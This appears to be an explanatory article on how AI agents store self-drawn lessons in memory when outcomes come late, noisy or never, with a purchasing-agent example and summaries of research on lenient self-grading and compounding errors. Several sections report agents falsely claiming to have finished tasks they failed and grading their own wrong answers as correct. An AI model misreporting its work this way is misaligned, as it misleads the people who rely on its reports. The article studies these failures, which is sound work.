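# How AI agents can learn from their own work when nothing can cheaply check the lesson

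## What does an agent learn from its own work, and what is missing without a cheap check?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task over many steps. It reads files or web pages, calls tools, sends messages, and uses the results to choose the next step. The model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training, which usually stay fixed after release. So an agent that spends an afternoon working out how to handle an awkward customer request will start from nothing when the same request arrives a week later, unless it has written something down.

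Many agents now keep a memory store, a lasting record outside the weights. They add notes to it after one task and read from it before the next. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this by default. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, as Claude works it saves the build commands, debugging insights and user preferences it decides are worth keeping, and it starts every later session with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes loaded.

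Many such notes are lessons, general statements about how to act that the agent draws from finished work, and a lesson can be wrong. In programming, an agent can often find this out within seconds by running the code. In writing, research, negotiation and personal advice, the result that would confirm a lesson may come months later, depend heavily on chance, or never reach the agent, and the agent can keep following the lesson anyway. It is an open question how much an agent can learn from such work, and what it should do with a lesson it can't confirm.

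### The memory loop

Most agents that learn in this way go through the same steps:

1. The agent attempts a task. One complete attempt, with everything the agent saw and did, is an episode.
2. An evaluator judges the result. This can be a test, a person, another model or the agent itself.
3. The agent reflects: the model reads back through the episode together with the judgement and writes a lesson in ordinary language.
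4. The agent puts the lesson in its memory store.
5. When a later task looks similar, the agent retrieves the lesson, whose text joins the instructions in front of the model, and acts on it.

The model itself is the same at the end as at the beginning. Only the text it reads has changed. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, writes the loop as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

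Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the model π picks an action a based on its current input x, its goals g and whatever the reading operation R retrieves from the memory M. The writing operation U then updates the memory using x, a, the environment's response o and a reward-like signal r. The equations assume that r is available, but essays and negotiations have no cheap check to supply it.

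This form of the loop dates back to the GPT-4 generation of models. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model criticised its own failed attempts in words and tried again with the criticism in its context. The agent kept at most three of these reflections. It solved 91% of the Python tasks in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. Reflexion mostly retried the same task, while later systems such as ExpeL and ReasoningBank draw lessons from both successes and failures and retrieve them for new tasks. The most ambitious of the later systems compress batches of similar episodes into a few general rules, and *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats them as a separate stage.

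### What the verdict contributes

A verifier is a procedure that checks whether a result is right. For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which are small programs that call a function with known inputs and compare its output with the expected answer.

Shinn and colleagues tested how their agent performs without unit tests or without written reflection, using fifty of the hardest HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. The agent solved 68% with both tests and reflection, 60% with tests only, and 52% with reflection only. They think that without tests the agent could no longer tell when its program was already correct, so it kept editing correct programs until they broke. Eight points is only four problems, so the sizes of these differences deserve little weight. The explanation is still plausible, and it doesn't depend on anything specific to Rust or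 GPT-4.

The verdict also has to be accurate. The agent in these experiments wrote its own tests, and 16.3% of the programs that passed them were wrong on MBPP, another set of Python problems, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. On MBPP, the full system did slightly worse than GPT-4 by itself (77.1% against 80.1%). *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that such agents need an outside acceptance signal that they can neither write nor observe. The loop therefore needs a cheap verifier, one that is quick, inexpensive and reliable enough to run on every episode.

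When a check is available, an agent can learn from very little feedback. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) ran agents through 97 simulated banking requests, four times each. After each episode the agent learned only whether the final state of the bank's database was correct, and wrote one rule of the form "when this, then that". After a failure it could record only what to avoid, because it had no evidence of what would have worked. This feedback raised the success rate to 1.6 times that of the same agent without memory. When the agent also received the verified solution after a failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, and each request was repeated, so a lesson could help with the same request that produced it. For writing or advice, the larger reservation is that the benchmark's feedback was always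 correct, a deliberate choice to keep the question of noisy feedback separate.

Hiding official results from an agent does not always make it much worse. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), GPT-6 Astra kept notes while working through eight kinds of physical task, such as inserting pegs and loading a dishwasher. Its mean score was 84.4 when it saw its official results and 77.8 when it did not. The success rate fell on four tasks when the results were hidden, but it rose on three. Official results probably matter less for these tasks than for writing a cover letter, because the agent can see whether a peg is in its hole but has nothing comparable to look at after sending a letter.

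Much of the research assumes that a verifier judges the agent's work. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the agent writes its lesson from the task instruction, the record of what it did and the verifier's result. But *Veritas* (2026), which proposes a way to generate verifiers automatically, notes that most tasks from real-world use come without one. According to *Verify by Doing* (2026), the agent then has only the request and whatever it can observe while working.

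### Outcomes that come late, come noisy or never come

Unit tests work so well because programming has several properties that make solutions easy to verify. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five such properties: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at the same time, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank good solutions by quality. Wei uses them to explain which tasks AI developers can train models to do, but they also determine whether an agent can check a lesson from its own work.

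Checking a lesson against its outcome can fail when the outcome is late, noisy or unobserved. A late outcome arrives only after the agent has had many occasions to use the lesson. A noisy outcome depends heavily on chance or on causes other than the agent's actions. An unobserved outcome never arrives, either because nobody reports it or because it concerns something that did not happen. Waiting helps with late outcomes and repetition helps with noisy ones, but neither helps with unobserved ones.

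For research ideas, the main problem is that feedback arrives late. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. The feedback is also noisy, because a good idea can fail in one laboratory if the experiment is run badly. The agent gets no feedback on ideas it talked its user out of.

For an essay, noise and missing outcomes matter more than delay. Its factual claims can be checked, though Wei points out that checking every statement may take longer than writing the essay did. Careful readers also disagree about whether an essay is good. The agent may receive a satisfaction rating, which is a proxy, meaning a signal it can measure now that stands in for the outcome that matters. The rating depends on the reader's mood and on whether the reader already agreed with the argument. The agent almost never learns what the reader understood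 or believed a month later.

An agent that negotiates a purchase learns the exact price immediately, but it can't judge from the price alone how well it negotiated. It would need to know the lowest price the seller would have accepted, which the seller has good reason to hide. The price is also a noisy measure of skill because some sellers are more desperate than others, and some consequences appear only later, such as whether the seller wants to deal with the same buyer again.

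An agent that gives personal advice doesn't normally see the result, because the person closes the conversation before acting on it. Finding out what happened takes a lot of work. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Participants discussed a problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes and, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, were asked about their well-being straight afterwards and again two weeks later. Of those who had the discussion, 75% reported that they had followed the advice, but it did not improve their well-being. An agent that counted following the advice as success would have marked three in four conversations as successes. Even the trial gives only an average, so an agent couldn't learn from it which advice helped which person.

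### Facts, wishes and causes

Some lessons hardly depend on how the agent's work turned out. The client's request is all the evidence an agent needs to learn "This client wants prices in euros", and it can learn "The supplier's office closes at noon on Fridays" from an observation. Such lessons can go out of date, and an agent can misread a remark, but it can correct these errors by looking again or asking. Largely for this reason, Du recommends that a memory store rank what the user stated above what the agent inferred. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes factual memory, which covers facts and preferences, from experiential memory, which covers strategies that the agent abstracts from past successes and failures.

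Lessons that claim a cause, such as "this works" or "that is why it failed", are the hard ones to check. They depend partly on what would have happened if the agent had done something else, and rereading the actual episode can't show that. Anything that happened alongside success could be mistaken for its cause. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to find the melting point of chocolate. The agent's stored attempts may link success with picking up the thermometer first, even though applying heat is what matters.

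An agent's notes on its own work often mix facts with claims about causes. In one example from *Reflexion*, an agent in a text game had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that was not there. Its reflection contained a fact, that the lamp was on desk 1, and a diagnosis, that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. On the next attempt it went to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp. The fact alone accounts for this success, but a success like this would also seem to confirm the diagnosis.

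Causal lessons can also override better evidence that the agent already has. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) invented 256 routine tasks, each with two tools and a log of several hundred earlier runs showing that one tool was clearly more reliable. In the relevant cases, the better tool had just failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that failure, and a fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run, given both the log and the lesson. It picked the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The lesson contained no observations that weren't in the log. Five of the eleven models tested showed little of this effect, and it shrank when the log explicitly stated that failures were independent. The choices were also artificial, with a single stored lesson. Still, these agents had the statistics that would have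 corrected the lesson, and a negotiating agent seldom has any.

### The purchasing agent

Suppose a company lets an agent buy its equipment. A seller asks 10,000 euros for a used packing machine. The agent opens at 7,000, the seller protests, and they settle on 8,500, which everyone at the company considers a good price. The agent reflects and writes "always open 30% below the asking price" in its memory store.

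The three figures are facts the agent could safely keep, but the rule goes well beyond them. Perhaps the seller needed the space by the end of the month and would have taken 8,500 from anybody. An opening offer of 8,000 might have led to the same price, and one of 6,000 might have got a better one or ended the conversation. The word "always" also extends whatever was true of this seller to all the others. All three conditions apply here: the seller's lowest acceptable price stays hidden, the next seller's circumstances will differ, and if this seller felt insulted, the company may not find out until next year, when he does not return its calls.

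The lesson also becomes harder to correct, because once the agent opens every deal at 30% below, it has no milder openings to compare with. Du calls this pattern self-reinforcing error. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) add that errors in this kind of memory accumulate and persist, whereas a bad look-up in a fixed library spoils a single answer.

The agent, or the people who build it, could do three things instead. It could store no lesson and keep at most the raw record of the deal, with its three prices and the messages that led to them. It could store a narrower version of the rule, covering only used machinery, say, as a provisional lesson that does not guide ordinary purchases until more evidence comes in. Or it could ask a person in the purchasing department to decide whether the agent should follow the rule.

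## What happens when an agent stores lessons that it graded itself?

The purchasing agent had no verifier for its rule about opening 30% below the asking price. The memory loop still requires a verdict before the agent writes anything down, and when nobody else supplies one, the agent usually grades its own episode without knowing the true outcome. The model that did the work, or a closely related one, rereads the episode and decides whether it went well. This self-grade is then stored in memory with the episode.

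Self-grades err mostly towards approval, which does more harm than erring equally in both directions would. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) describes how this leads an agent to repeat its mistakes. The agent gives a wrong episode a good grade. When a similar task comes up, it retrieves the episode, takes it for a success and repeats the mistake, then gives the repetition a good grade too. The paper calls this reward inflation because the stored grade steers what the agent does later, as a reward does in reinforcement learning, although nobody retrains the model.

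### How lenient are self-grades?

Leniency is the share of wrong results that a grader marks as correct. To measure it, Asadolahi and colleagues had models answer factual questions and grade their own answers without seeing the correct ones, then compared the grades with the truth. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. Each figure pools three runs and is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. The researchers didn't determine which answers were correct in the same way for every model, so the figures can't be used to rank the three, but they do show that the problem isn't limited to one developer's models.

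The same leniency does more damage when the agent is wrong more often. In one set of 300 answers, Haiku marked 144 of its own as correct, but only 15 of those were. (This implies a leniency of at least 45%, so the 31% must come from a different set of answers.) When most of the questions are too hard for the model, nearly all the answers a lenient grader accepts are wrong.

Agents that carry out longer tasks show the same tendency. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested agents that announce when they have finished, using a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps. The agents had claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. Models that reason at length before answering did no better, and false claims were more common on easier tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents estimated their chance of success after finishing a task. In the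 worst case, Gemini estimated 77% when the true rate was 22%. Asking the agent to look for bugs in the work improved the estimates, but they were still overconfident.

All of these measurements come from tasks with a verifier, because measuring leniency requires comparing the agent's grade with the correct one. Nobody can measure it the same way for a cover letter or a negotiation, but there is little reason to expect it to be lower there.

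### How a good grade gives a wrong episode influence

Asadolahi and colleagues model a stored episode's influence as the probability that the agent retrieves it, multiplied by the weight the agent gives it once retrieved. A lenient grade can raise either factor.

The retrieval channel exists when the memory store prefers episodes with high grades. Suppose the chance of retrieving an episode is proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is its grade, between 0 and 1, and T sets how strongly the store favours high grades (a lower T means a stronger preference). Take a store with 80 correct episodes, 20 wrong ones and T = 0.5. If the grades are honest, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, each correct episode is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to come up as a wrong one, and wrong episodes make up 3% of what the agent retrieves. If the agent has graded all its wrong episodes as correct, they make up 20%.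 Their share has grown about sixfold. In general, when W wrong episodes receive a grade of b instead of 0 and there are R correct ones, their share grows by the factor

A = e^(b/T) · (W + R·e^(1/T)) / (W·e^(b/T) + R·e^(1/T)),

which can't exceed e^(b/T).

Grades affect the agent even if the store ignores them and retrieves purely by similarity. The agent sees the grade next to each retrieved episode, imitates the ones marked correct, and treats the ones marked wrong as warnings or gives them less weight. If it gives an episode marked correct three times the weight of one marked wrong, leniently marking a wrong episode correct triples its influence. If the store also favors episodes marked correct when retrieving, the two effects multiply.

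Developers can keep an agent's grades from affecting which memories it retrieves by retrieving on similarity alone, and they could in principle hide the grades from the agent as well. Hiding them would help less with lessons than with episodes, because the wording of a lesson already includes a judgment. "Always open 30% below the asking price" implies that the opening worked, even without a score.

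### A worked example of the feedback

Wrong episodes with influence cause more wrong episodes, and these go back into the store. Asadolahi and colleagues describe this feedback with two equations. Let p be the wrong share of trusted memory, which means the share of episodes with a passing grade that are in fact wrong. The agent's error rate on new tasks is

e = e₀ + κp

where e₀ is the base error, the rate at which the agent errs when nothing in its trusted memory is wrong, and κ is the coupling, which says how strongly wrong memories raise the error rate. With a coupling of 0.38, an agent whose trusted memory is entirely wrong errs 38 percentage points more often than one whose trusted memory is clean. The new episodes then pass through the grader. It lets through a share ℓ of the wrong ones (its leniency) and a share s of the right ones (its sensitivity), so the wrong share among newly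 trusted episodes is

q = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s).

The store drifts towards this mix, which changes p, which changes e again.

Suppose the base error is 0.4, the leniency 0.4, the sensitivity 0.9 and the coupling 0.38. Out of 100 tasks, the agent gets 40 wrong and marks 16 of those as correct. It gets 60 right and marks 54 of those as correct. So 16 of its 70 trusted episodes are wrong, about 23%. Without feedback the share would stay there. With feedback, those 16 episodes raise the error rate on the next tasks to 49%, and the wrong share climbs again:

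| Round | Wrong share of trusted memory | Error rate on the next tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 40% |
| 1 | 23% | 49% |
| 2 | 30% | 51% |
| 3 | 32% | 52% |
| Limit | 33% | 53% |

Asadolahi and colleagues measured these coupling and sensitivity values on a database benchmark. The base error and the leniency are round numbers for illustration, though the leniency is close to what they found for GPT-5.4 on factual questions.

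In this example, the wrong share of trusted memory levels off. It would keep growing until all trusted memory was wrong only if the coupling were above roughly 0.63. The grader's leniency matters a great deal. At 0.1 instead of 0.4, the wrong share settles at about 8%, and feedback accounts for less than one percentage point of that because a stricter grader accepts few wrong lessons for the loop to amplify.

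### Does the loop show up in a real agent?

The database benchmark is BIRD, a set of 1,534 questions that an agent has to turn into SQL queries. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past episodes with their grades, wrote a query, graded it and stored the episode with its grade. The researchers used the official check, which runs each query and compares its output with the correct one, but the agent never saw the results.

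The error rate rose with the share of retrieved episodes that were trusted but wrong, from 32% when none were to 61% when all were. A straight-line fit to the data gives the coupling of 0.38. The self-grades were close to useless, because the agent passed 76% of its wrong queries and 90% of its right ones. From these values, the model predicts that 45% of trusted memory will be wrong, compared with 28% without feedback. The actual figure was 42%.

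This agreement is weaker evidence for the feedback than it appears. The 28% was calculated for an agent that errs on 32% of questions when its memory is clean, but no agent with a consistently clean memory was tested. The same agent with no memory erred on 47.6%. With that error rate and no feedback, the formula gives a wrong share of 43%, which fits the observed 42% at least as well. The 32% comes from questions that happened to retrieve clean episodes, and those questions may have been easier. Asadolahi and colleagues partly address this objection by showing that the error rate rises with wrong memories within each of the benchmark's three difficulty levels. But some databases are probably harder than others, and similar past questions will often concern the same database, so a hard database could produce both wrong memories and wrong new answers.

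An intervention provides better evidence that wrong memories do harm. LUCID, a correction method from Asadolahi and colleagues, lowers an episode's grade when other signals suggest that the episode is wrong, and changes nothing else about the agent. Accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9%, so trusting wrong episodes seems to make the agent less accurate. It is still uncertain how strongly the errors compound over time.

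### When the verdict is right and the diagnosis is wrong

An agent can draw a bad lesson from a correct verdict because it still has to work out why it failed. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) studied this in public logs of Reflexion, where the agent received a correct pass-or-fail verdict after each attempt but diagnosed its failures itself.

Most of the analysis concerns ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. The agent wrote at least one reflection in 50 of the game's 134 environments. In 16 of those 50, the memory became stuck, meaning that at least half of the later reflections were near-copies of earlier ones. Dixit and colleagues found that none of the 121 reflections in the stuck environments named the object that the task was about. In one environment, the agent had to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave,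 even though the correct task appeared on screen at the start of every attempt.

Stuck memory was less common when the feedback was more specific. With only pass or fail, the rate was 32% on ALFWorld and 82% (55 of 67 cases) on WebShop, a simulated online shop. On the programming problems of HumanEval, where the agent could see which unit test had failed, it was 17% (4 of 23). Dixit and colleagues also report 46% for a set of multi-step questions, but that figure measures something different because it counts questions the agent never got right. Their explanation is that a bare "fail" doesn't show which step went wrong, so the model makes up a plausible cause. On WebShop, 56% of the reflections in stuck cases described the failure, such as clicking on the wrong item, without identifying which size, colour or price requirement the agent had missed.

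The explanation is reasonable, but the comparison between benchmarks doesn't establish it. ALFWorld and WebShop give the same kind of feedback, yet they differ more than ALFWorld and HumanEval do. A change within ALFWorld is more informative. Before the model wrote its reflection, a small program showed it which actions had had no effect. The share of reflections naming the right object rose to 86%, and the average share of near-copies fell from 0.64 to 0.10. These much better reflections improved the agent's results only slightly, and it solved only three of the 16 stuck environments.

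To test whether the bad notes had hurt performance, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 environments and wiped the memory before each attempt. In two of them, the agent succeeded on the first attempt, where it had needed seven and eight attempts with its notes. In the other 14, it still failed ten times in a row, which suggests that those tasks were too hard for the model with or without notes. So only two cases provide evidence that stuck memory made the agent perform worse. The paper is also inconsistent about the original runs, since it lists how many attempts each stuck environment took to solve but counts none of them as solved.

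The main logs come from gpt-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old. When Dixit and colleagues repeated the runs with gpt-4o-mini, also no longer recent, all 142 reflections named the right object. But the reflections repeated each other almost as often as before (0.53 compared with 0.64), and the agent again solved two of the 16. Current models are unlikely to mistake a mug for a tomato, but they can still misread a bare verdict. In Nakayashiki's test, chance failures led six of eleven recent models to make worse choices. When outcomes come late, a bare verdict is often all an agent gets, since a lost sale or a rejected grant application rarely comes with a list of the steps that failed.

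### When the result is right and the lesson is wrong

Success can mislead an agent as well. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that attempts each task eight times and writes lessons by comparing the attempts. Its test benchmarks included WebArena, in which agents use working copies of websites such as a shop and a code-hosting service. A model read the records of the 7,937 runs that the official grader accepted and flagged 412 of them, about 5%, as successes for the wrong reasons. In 192 of the flagged runs, the correct answer was "N/A" because nothing on the site matched the request, and the grader accepted the run although the agent had given no final answer.

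Two people checked a sample of these labels. They agreed with each other and reached a clear conclusion on 94 flagged runs, and they confirmed the label on 86 of them. The model's labels are therefore fairly reliable, but the model saw both the official result and the reference answer, which an agent at work would not have.

A case from an earlier version of the system shows how such a success can produce a bad lesson. The task was to find the repositories with more than 100 stars that the user had contributed to. There were none, so the right answer was "N/A", and the system used the accepted runs to write a lesson that advised answering "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. The lesson is true, but it doesn't explain how to find out whether any repository passes. The agent retrieved it on three related tasks for which suitable repositories did exist, answered "N/A" in all eight attempts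 at each, and failed every time.

A later version of the system produced a lesson on how to list the user's projects, sort them by stars and check the counts, and the agent then succeeded in all eight attempts at each of the three tasks. Song and colleagues note that this is not a clean test, because the later system both kept lucky successes out of the comparison and stopped showing the reference answer to the model that wrote the lesson. In a separate experiment, they replaced the flagging model with plain success and failure labels, and success rates fell by 1.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the website. That change also removed the written diagnoses of failed attempts, so luck accounts for only part of the drop.

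Lessons from lucky successes don't always do harm. In Nakayashiki's experiment, some lessons came from runs in which the less reliable tool had happened to succeed. Reading such a lesson made agents hardly more likely to choose that tool again than they already were in those circumstances. But those agents could also check the log of earlier runs, while the agent on the code-hosting site had only the lesson.

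The 5% figure also comes from tasks with definite answers. An agent that sells or negotiates probably has a larger share of lucky successes, and no reference answer to flag them with.

### How a wrong lesson outlives its evidence

Self-reinforcing error, in which a lesson keeps the agent from gathering evidence against it, also appears in agents' own notes. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reproduces notes that agents kept while exploring a simulated world made of blocks. One agent labelled as "verified" the false claim that jumping lifts it only about two centimetres and is useless for climbing. Later in the notes, this claim became advice that climbing was a dead end. An agent that follows this advice has no reason to jump at an obstacle again.

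*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studied an agent that writes its own memory store and can only add to it, and found that labeling entries "verified" did not protect the agent. The labels changed outcomes only when they tracked whether entries were true. The agent's own labels didn't, because it judged entries by what it had already read in the store.

Deleting a wrong lesson may not be enough either. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a problem it calls error reproduction. A stored rule shapes what the agent does, and the record of what it did is stored too. When the agent later reflects on those records, it can arrive at the same rule again, even if somebody has deleted the original. Suppose the purchasing department deletes the 30% rule after a year. The store still holds the deals that the agent made under it, all with the same opening, and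 most of them presumably closed at a price somebody was happy with. If the agent looks for a pattern in those deals, it will find one. Wang and colleagues found associations between faulty rules and the rules that agents generated afterwards, which fits this account but doesn't prove it. They accept that keeping only raw records reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### Does self-graded memory still beat no memory?

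On BIRD, the agent with self-graded memory answered 54.0% of the questions correctly, against 52.4% for the same agent with no memory. It scored higher even though its grader passed three quarters of its wrong queries and 42% of its trusted memory was wrong.

The likely reason is that right episodes helped more than wrong ones hurt. A past query on the same database shows which tables exist and how entries are spelled, and some of that is useful even when the query is wrong. As a rough estimate that takes the coupling of 0.38 at face value, memory would stop helping overall once about 41% of the retrieved episodes were both trusted and wrong. In the experiment, 34% were. Asadolahi and colleagues similarly say that self-graded memory can help as long as what looks right usually is right. That condition holds reasonably well for database queries but is much more doubtful for personal advice,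 which can sound wise to both the agent and the person without helping the person.

The gap on BIRD is also small, about 25 questions out of 1,534. The agent with memory scored 53.8% and 54.2% on two orderings of the questions, but there is only one result for the comparison agent, and Asadolahi and colleagues give no margin of error for the difference. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) repeated the tests of two memory-based methods several times and found gaps of up to ten points between the best and worst runs of the same experiment. It also found that results depended strongly on the order of the tasks. The BIRD result is therefore good evidence that a lenient grader doesn't have to make memory harmful, but only weak evidence that self-graded memory helps.

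Ordinary memory systems gain about a point or two even with correct verdicts. In the WebArena tests by Song and colleagues, the existing systems Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank received the official results and reference answers while they built their memories. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they scored 64.0% and 64.4%, compared with 64.2% for the same model without memory. Hippo scored 72.9%.

Hippo also provides the strongest evidence for letting a model judge its own work. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the same model did the work, judged it and wrote the lessons, and the judge had no access to the official results or reference solutions. The share of problems solved still rose from 81.5% to 88.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The system made eight attempts at every problem before it wrote any lessons, which takes more compute but let it compare the attempts. Programming also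 leaves plenty of evidence in the record, such as error messages and the output of tests the agent ran itself. A judge that reads the transcript of a negotiation has much less evidence, and nobody can repeat a negotiation eight times with the same seller. Song and colleagues add that a model judging its own work may let errors through because it shares the blind spots that produced them.

Stored lessons can also go from helping an agent to harming it as the store grows. Song and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol through a long series of programming tasks and tested it at intervals, both on the first 50 tasks and on 50 that it had never seen. Two memory systems, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, helped at first but later fell below the agent without memory on both sets, while their stores kept growing. After 400 tasks, ReasoningBank held 665 entries and Hippo, which replaces and deletes old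 lessons, held 83. With Hippo, the agent then solved 82% of the unseen tasks, 22 points more than with the better of the other two. Song and colleagues, who built Hippo, used only one sequence of tasks and small test sets. They suggest that new entries may have crowded out useful old ones, or that the agents may have overrated flawed work and then kept retrieving the lessons they drew from it, but they did not test which was responsible.

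## How much can late or noisy results teach?

Some agents eventually find out how their work turned out, for example when a seller signs, reviewers reject a paper, or a customer leaves a rating. The agent can't grade these results leniently because they come from outside. But a single result is weak evidence for a lesson, because it depends partly on chance and on causes that have nothing to do with the agent. Some results measure something other than what the agent is supposed to achieve.

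### How many deals does a comparison take?

Suppose the purchasing company wants to know whether opening 30% below the asking price closes more deals than opening 15% below. It assigns the two openings at random and counts the deals that close. By the usual standards, the test should find a difference only one time in twenty when there is none (5% significance), and should find a real difference of the expected size four times in five (80% power). The number of deals needed for each opening is then roughly

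n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two closing rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the two standards. Because the formula squares the difference between the rates, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of deals.

| Closing rate of the worse tactic | Closing rate of the better tactic | Deals needed for each tactic |
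|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 17 |
| 50% | 70% | 90 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% | 52% | 9,800 |

A company that finishes one negotiation every working day could tell 70% from 50% in under nine months, but it would need more than twelve years to tell 55% from 50%.

An agent that writes a lesson after one deal is at the other extreme. Suppose it thinks its opening is equally likely to have a closing rate of 55% or 50%. One signed deal raises the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 52%, and ten in a row would raise it to 72%. Trying two openings ten times each and keeping the one that closed more deals isn't much better. If their true rates are 55% and 50%, the worse opening comes out ahead about a third of the time, and the two tie about one time in six.

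An agent doesn't always need evidence as strong as a clinical trial's. If both openings are easy to use and the agent can switch back later, choosing whichever is ahead is still better than choosing at random, and the wrong choice loses only five deals in a hundred. But storing the leading opening as a rule can do harm, because the rule doesn't show that a few more deals could have put the other opening ahead.

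An agent usually learns more from a graded result, such as a price, than from a yes or a no. If final prices vary with a standard deviation of ten percentage points of the asking price, and one opening lowers the average price by two points, about 390 deals for each opening are enough to detect the difference. Mistakes in the record raise the number of deals needed. If the agent misreads one outcome in ten, in either direction, a true gap of five points shrinks to four and the number needed rises from 1,560 to about 2,450.

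Delay doesn't change these numbers, but the agent has to keep acting while it waits. If it takes six months to learn whether a purchase was good, an agent that makes one purchase every working day will make about 125 more based on the same lesson before it finds out how the first turned out.

An agent that serves thousands of companies could collect results from 3,000 deals in a day, which is probably the best hope of learning small effects. But pooling those results only helps if a tactic works about equally well with everyone. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models play buyer and seller under seven instructions, such as being cunning, valuing fairness or answering tit for tat. They found that no instruction did best against every opponent, and proved that no single policy can in these games. For example, a tactic that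 closes 55% of deals on average might close 70% with half of the sellers and 40% with the other half. If the alternative closes 50% with everybody, an agent that follows the pooled lesson everywhere does worse with that second half.

An agent may not learn even from exact, immediate results. Liu and colleagues also had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargain for twenty rounds. In most pairings of instructions, rewards were about the same in the last five rounds as in the first five, even though the agent could read the whole history. The model is more than a year old, and newer ones may adapt better.

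### Which part of the work earned the result?

The price of the packing machine reflected the agent's plan to open at 7,000 euros, its tone and timing in carrying out the plan, and the seller's circumstances. Credit assignment means working out which causes of a result deserve credit or blame. It remains a problem even when the result is perfectly reliable, because a single price or signature reflects the combined effect of all the causes.

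*CHIME* (Ye, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that addresses one part of the problem, separating the effects of a plan from those of its execution. The agent has a planner that breaks a task into steps and an executor that carries them out. The executor can make a sound plan fail by calling a tool incorrectly, or recover from a flawed plan and succeed, so the system stores planning lessons and execution lessons separately. After each episode, a model reads the plan, the record and the result, and attributes the result to planning, execution, both or neither. The system stores nothing when the model chooses "neither", which covers outside causes and cases with too little evidence.

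Each lesson also has a value between −1 and 1. If a lesson with value v has been through n uses, its value after the next use becomes

(n·v + δ) / (n + 1)

The term δ depends on the model's confidence in its diagnosis. It is positive if the lesson's stage was credited with a success, negative if the model judged that the lesson had misled the agent, and zero otherwise. A lesson with a value of 0.5 after four uses drops to 0.22 if the model judges with 90% confidence that it was misleading. If the model attributes the failure to something else, δ is zero and the value falls only to 0.4, so a good lesson loses much less value when the executor made a mistake or the website was down.

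Ye and colleagues tested the system on four benchmarks, including simulated customer service and web research. With Qwen3.5-Flash, the agent solved 31.7% of tasks it had not seen before when it had no memory, 32.4% with lessons drawn directly from results, and 34.9% with lessons drawn after the attribution step. Lessons therefore raised the success rate by less than one percentage point without attribution and by about three with it. The attribution step helped on all four benchmarks.

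Differences of this size may still be partly due to chance. When the researchers removed only the execution lessons, the average success rate fell to 30.1%, below that of the agent with no memory. Most of that drop came from the web research benchmark, where success fell to 9%, and it is hard to see why planning lessons alone would do so much damage.

When asked repeatedly, the model gave the same attribution in 88% to 98% of cases, but it could be misreading the record the same way each time. A better test was to repeat failed episodes with only the newly written lesson in memory, and 56% to 68% of the diagnosed failures did not recur. Some of them would probably have disappeared on a second attempt anyway. A purchasing agent also can't run this test, because the seller would remember the first conversation. Every benchmark supplied the result of each episode, so the model only had to explain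 it. In advice or writing, it would often have to guess the result too.

### A signed deal can still be a bad one

An agent negotiating a deal learns immediately whether it is signed, but only later what it was worth. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) uses a simulation to show how far apart these two results can be. Six invented countries bargain over tariffs and trade shares for five simulated years. An agreement in conversation has no effect until software has turned it into specific terms, checked that they are feasible and recorded both signatures. At the end of each quarter, the simulation calculates how much every exporter actually delivers.

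Suppose an exporter can supply 100 units and has agreed to send 80 to one country and 70 to another. With equal priority, the first receives about 53 and the second about 47. The first country gets a third less than it expected because of a deal it took no part in. The simulation then updates each country's economy and scores the country on an index that combines growth, inflation, unemployment, the trade balance and progress towards its trade targets.

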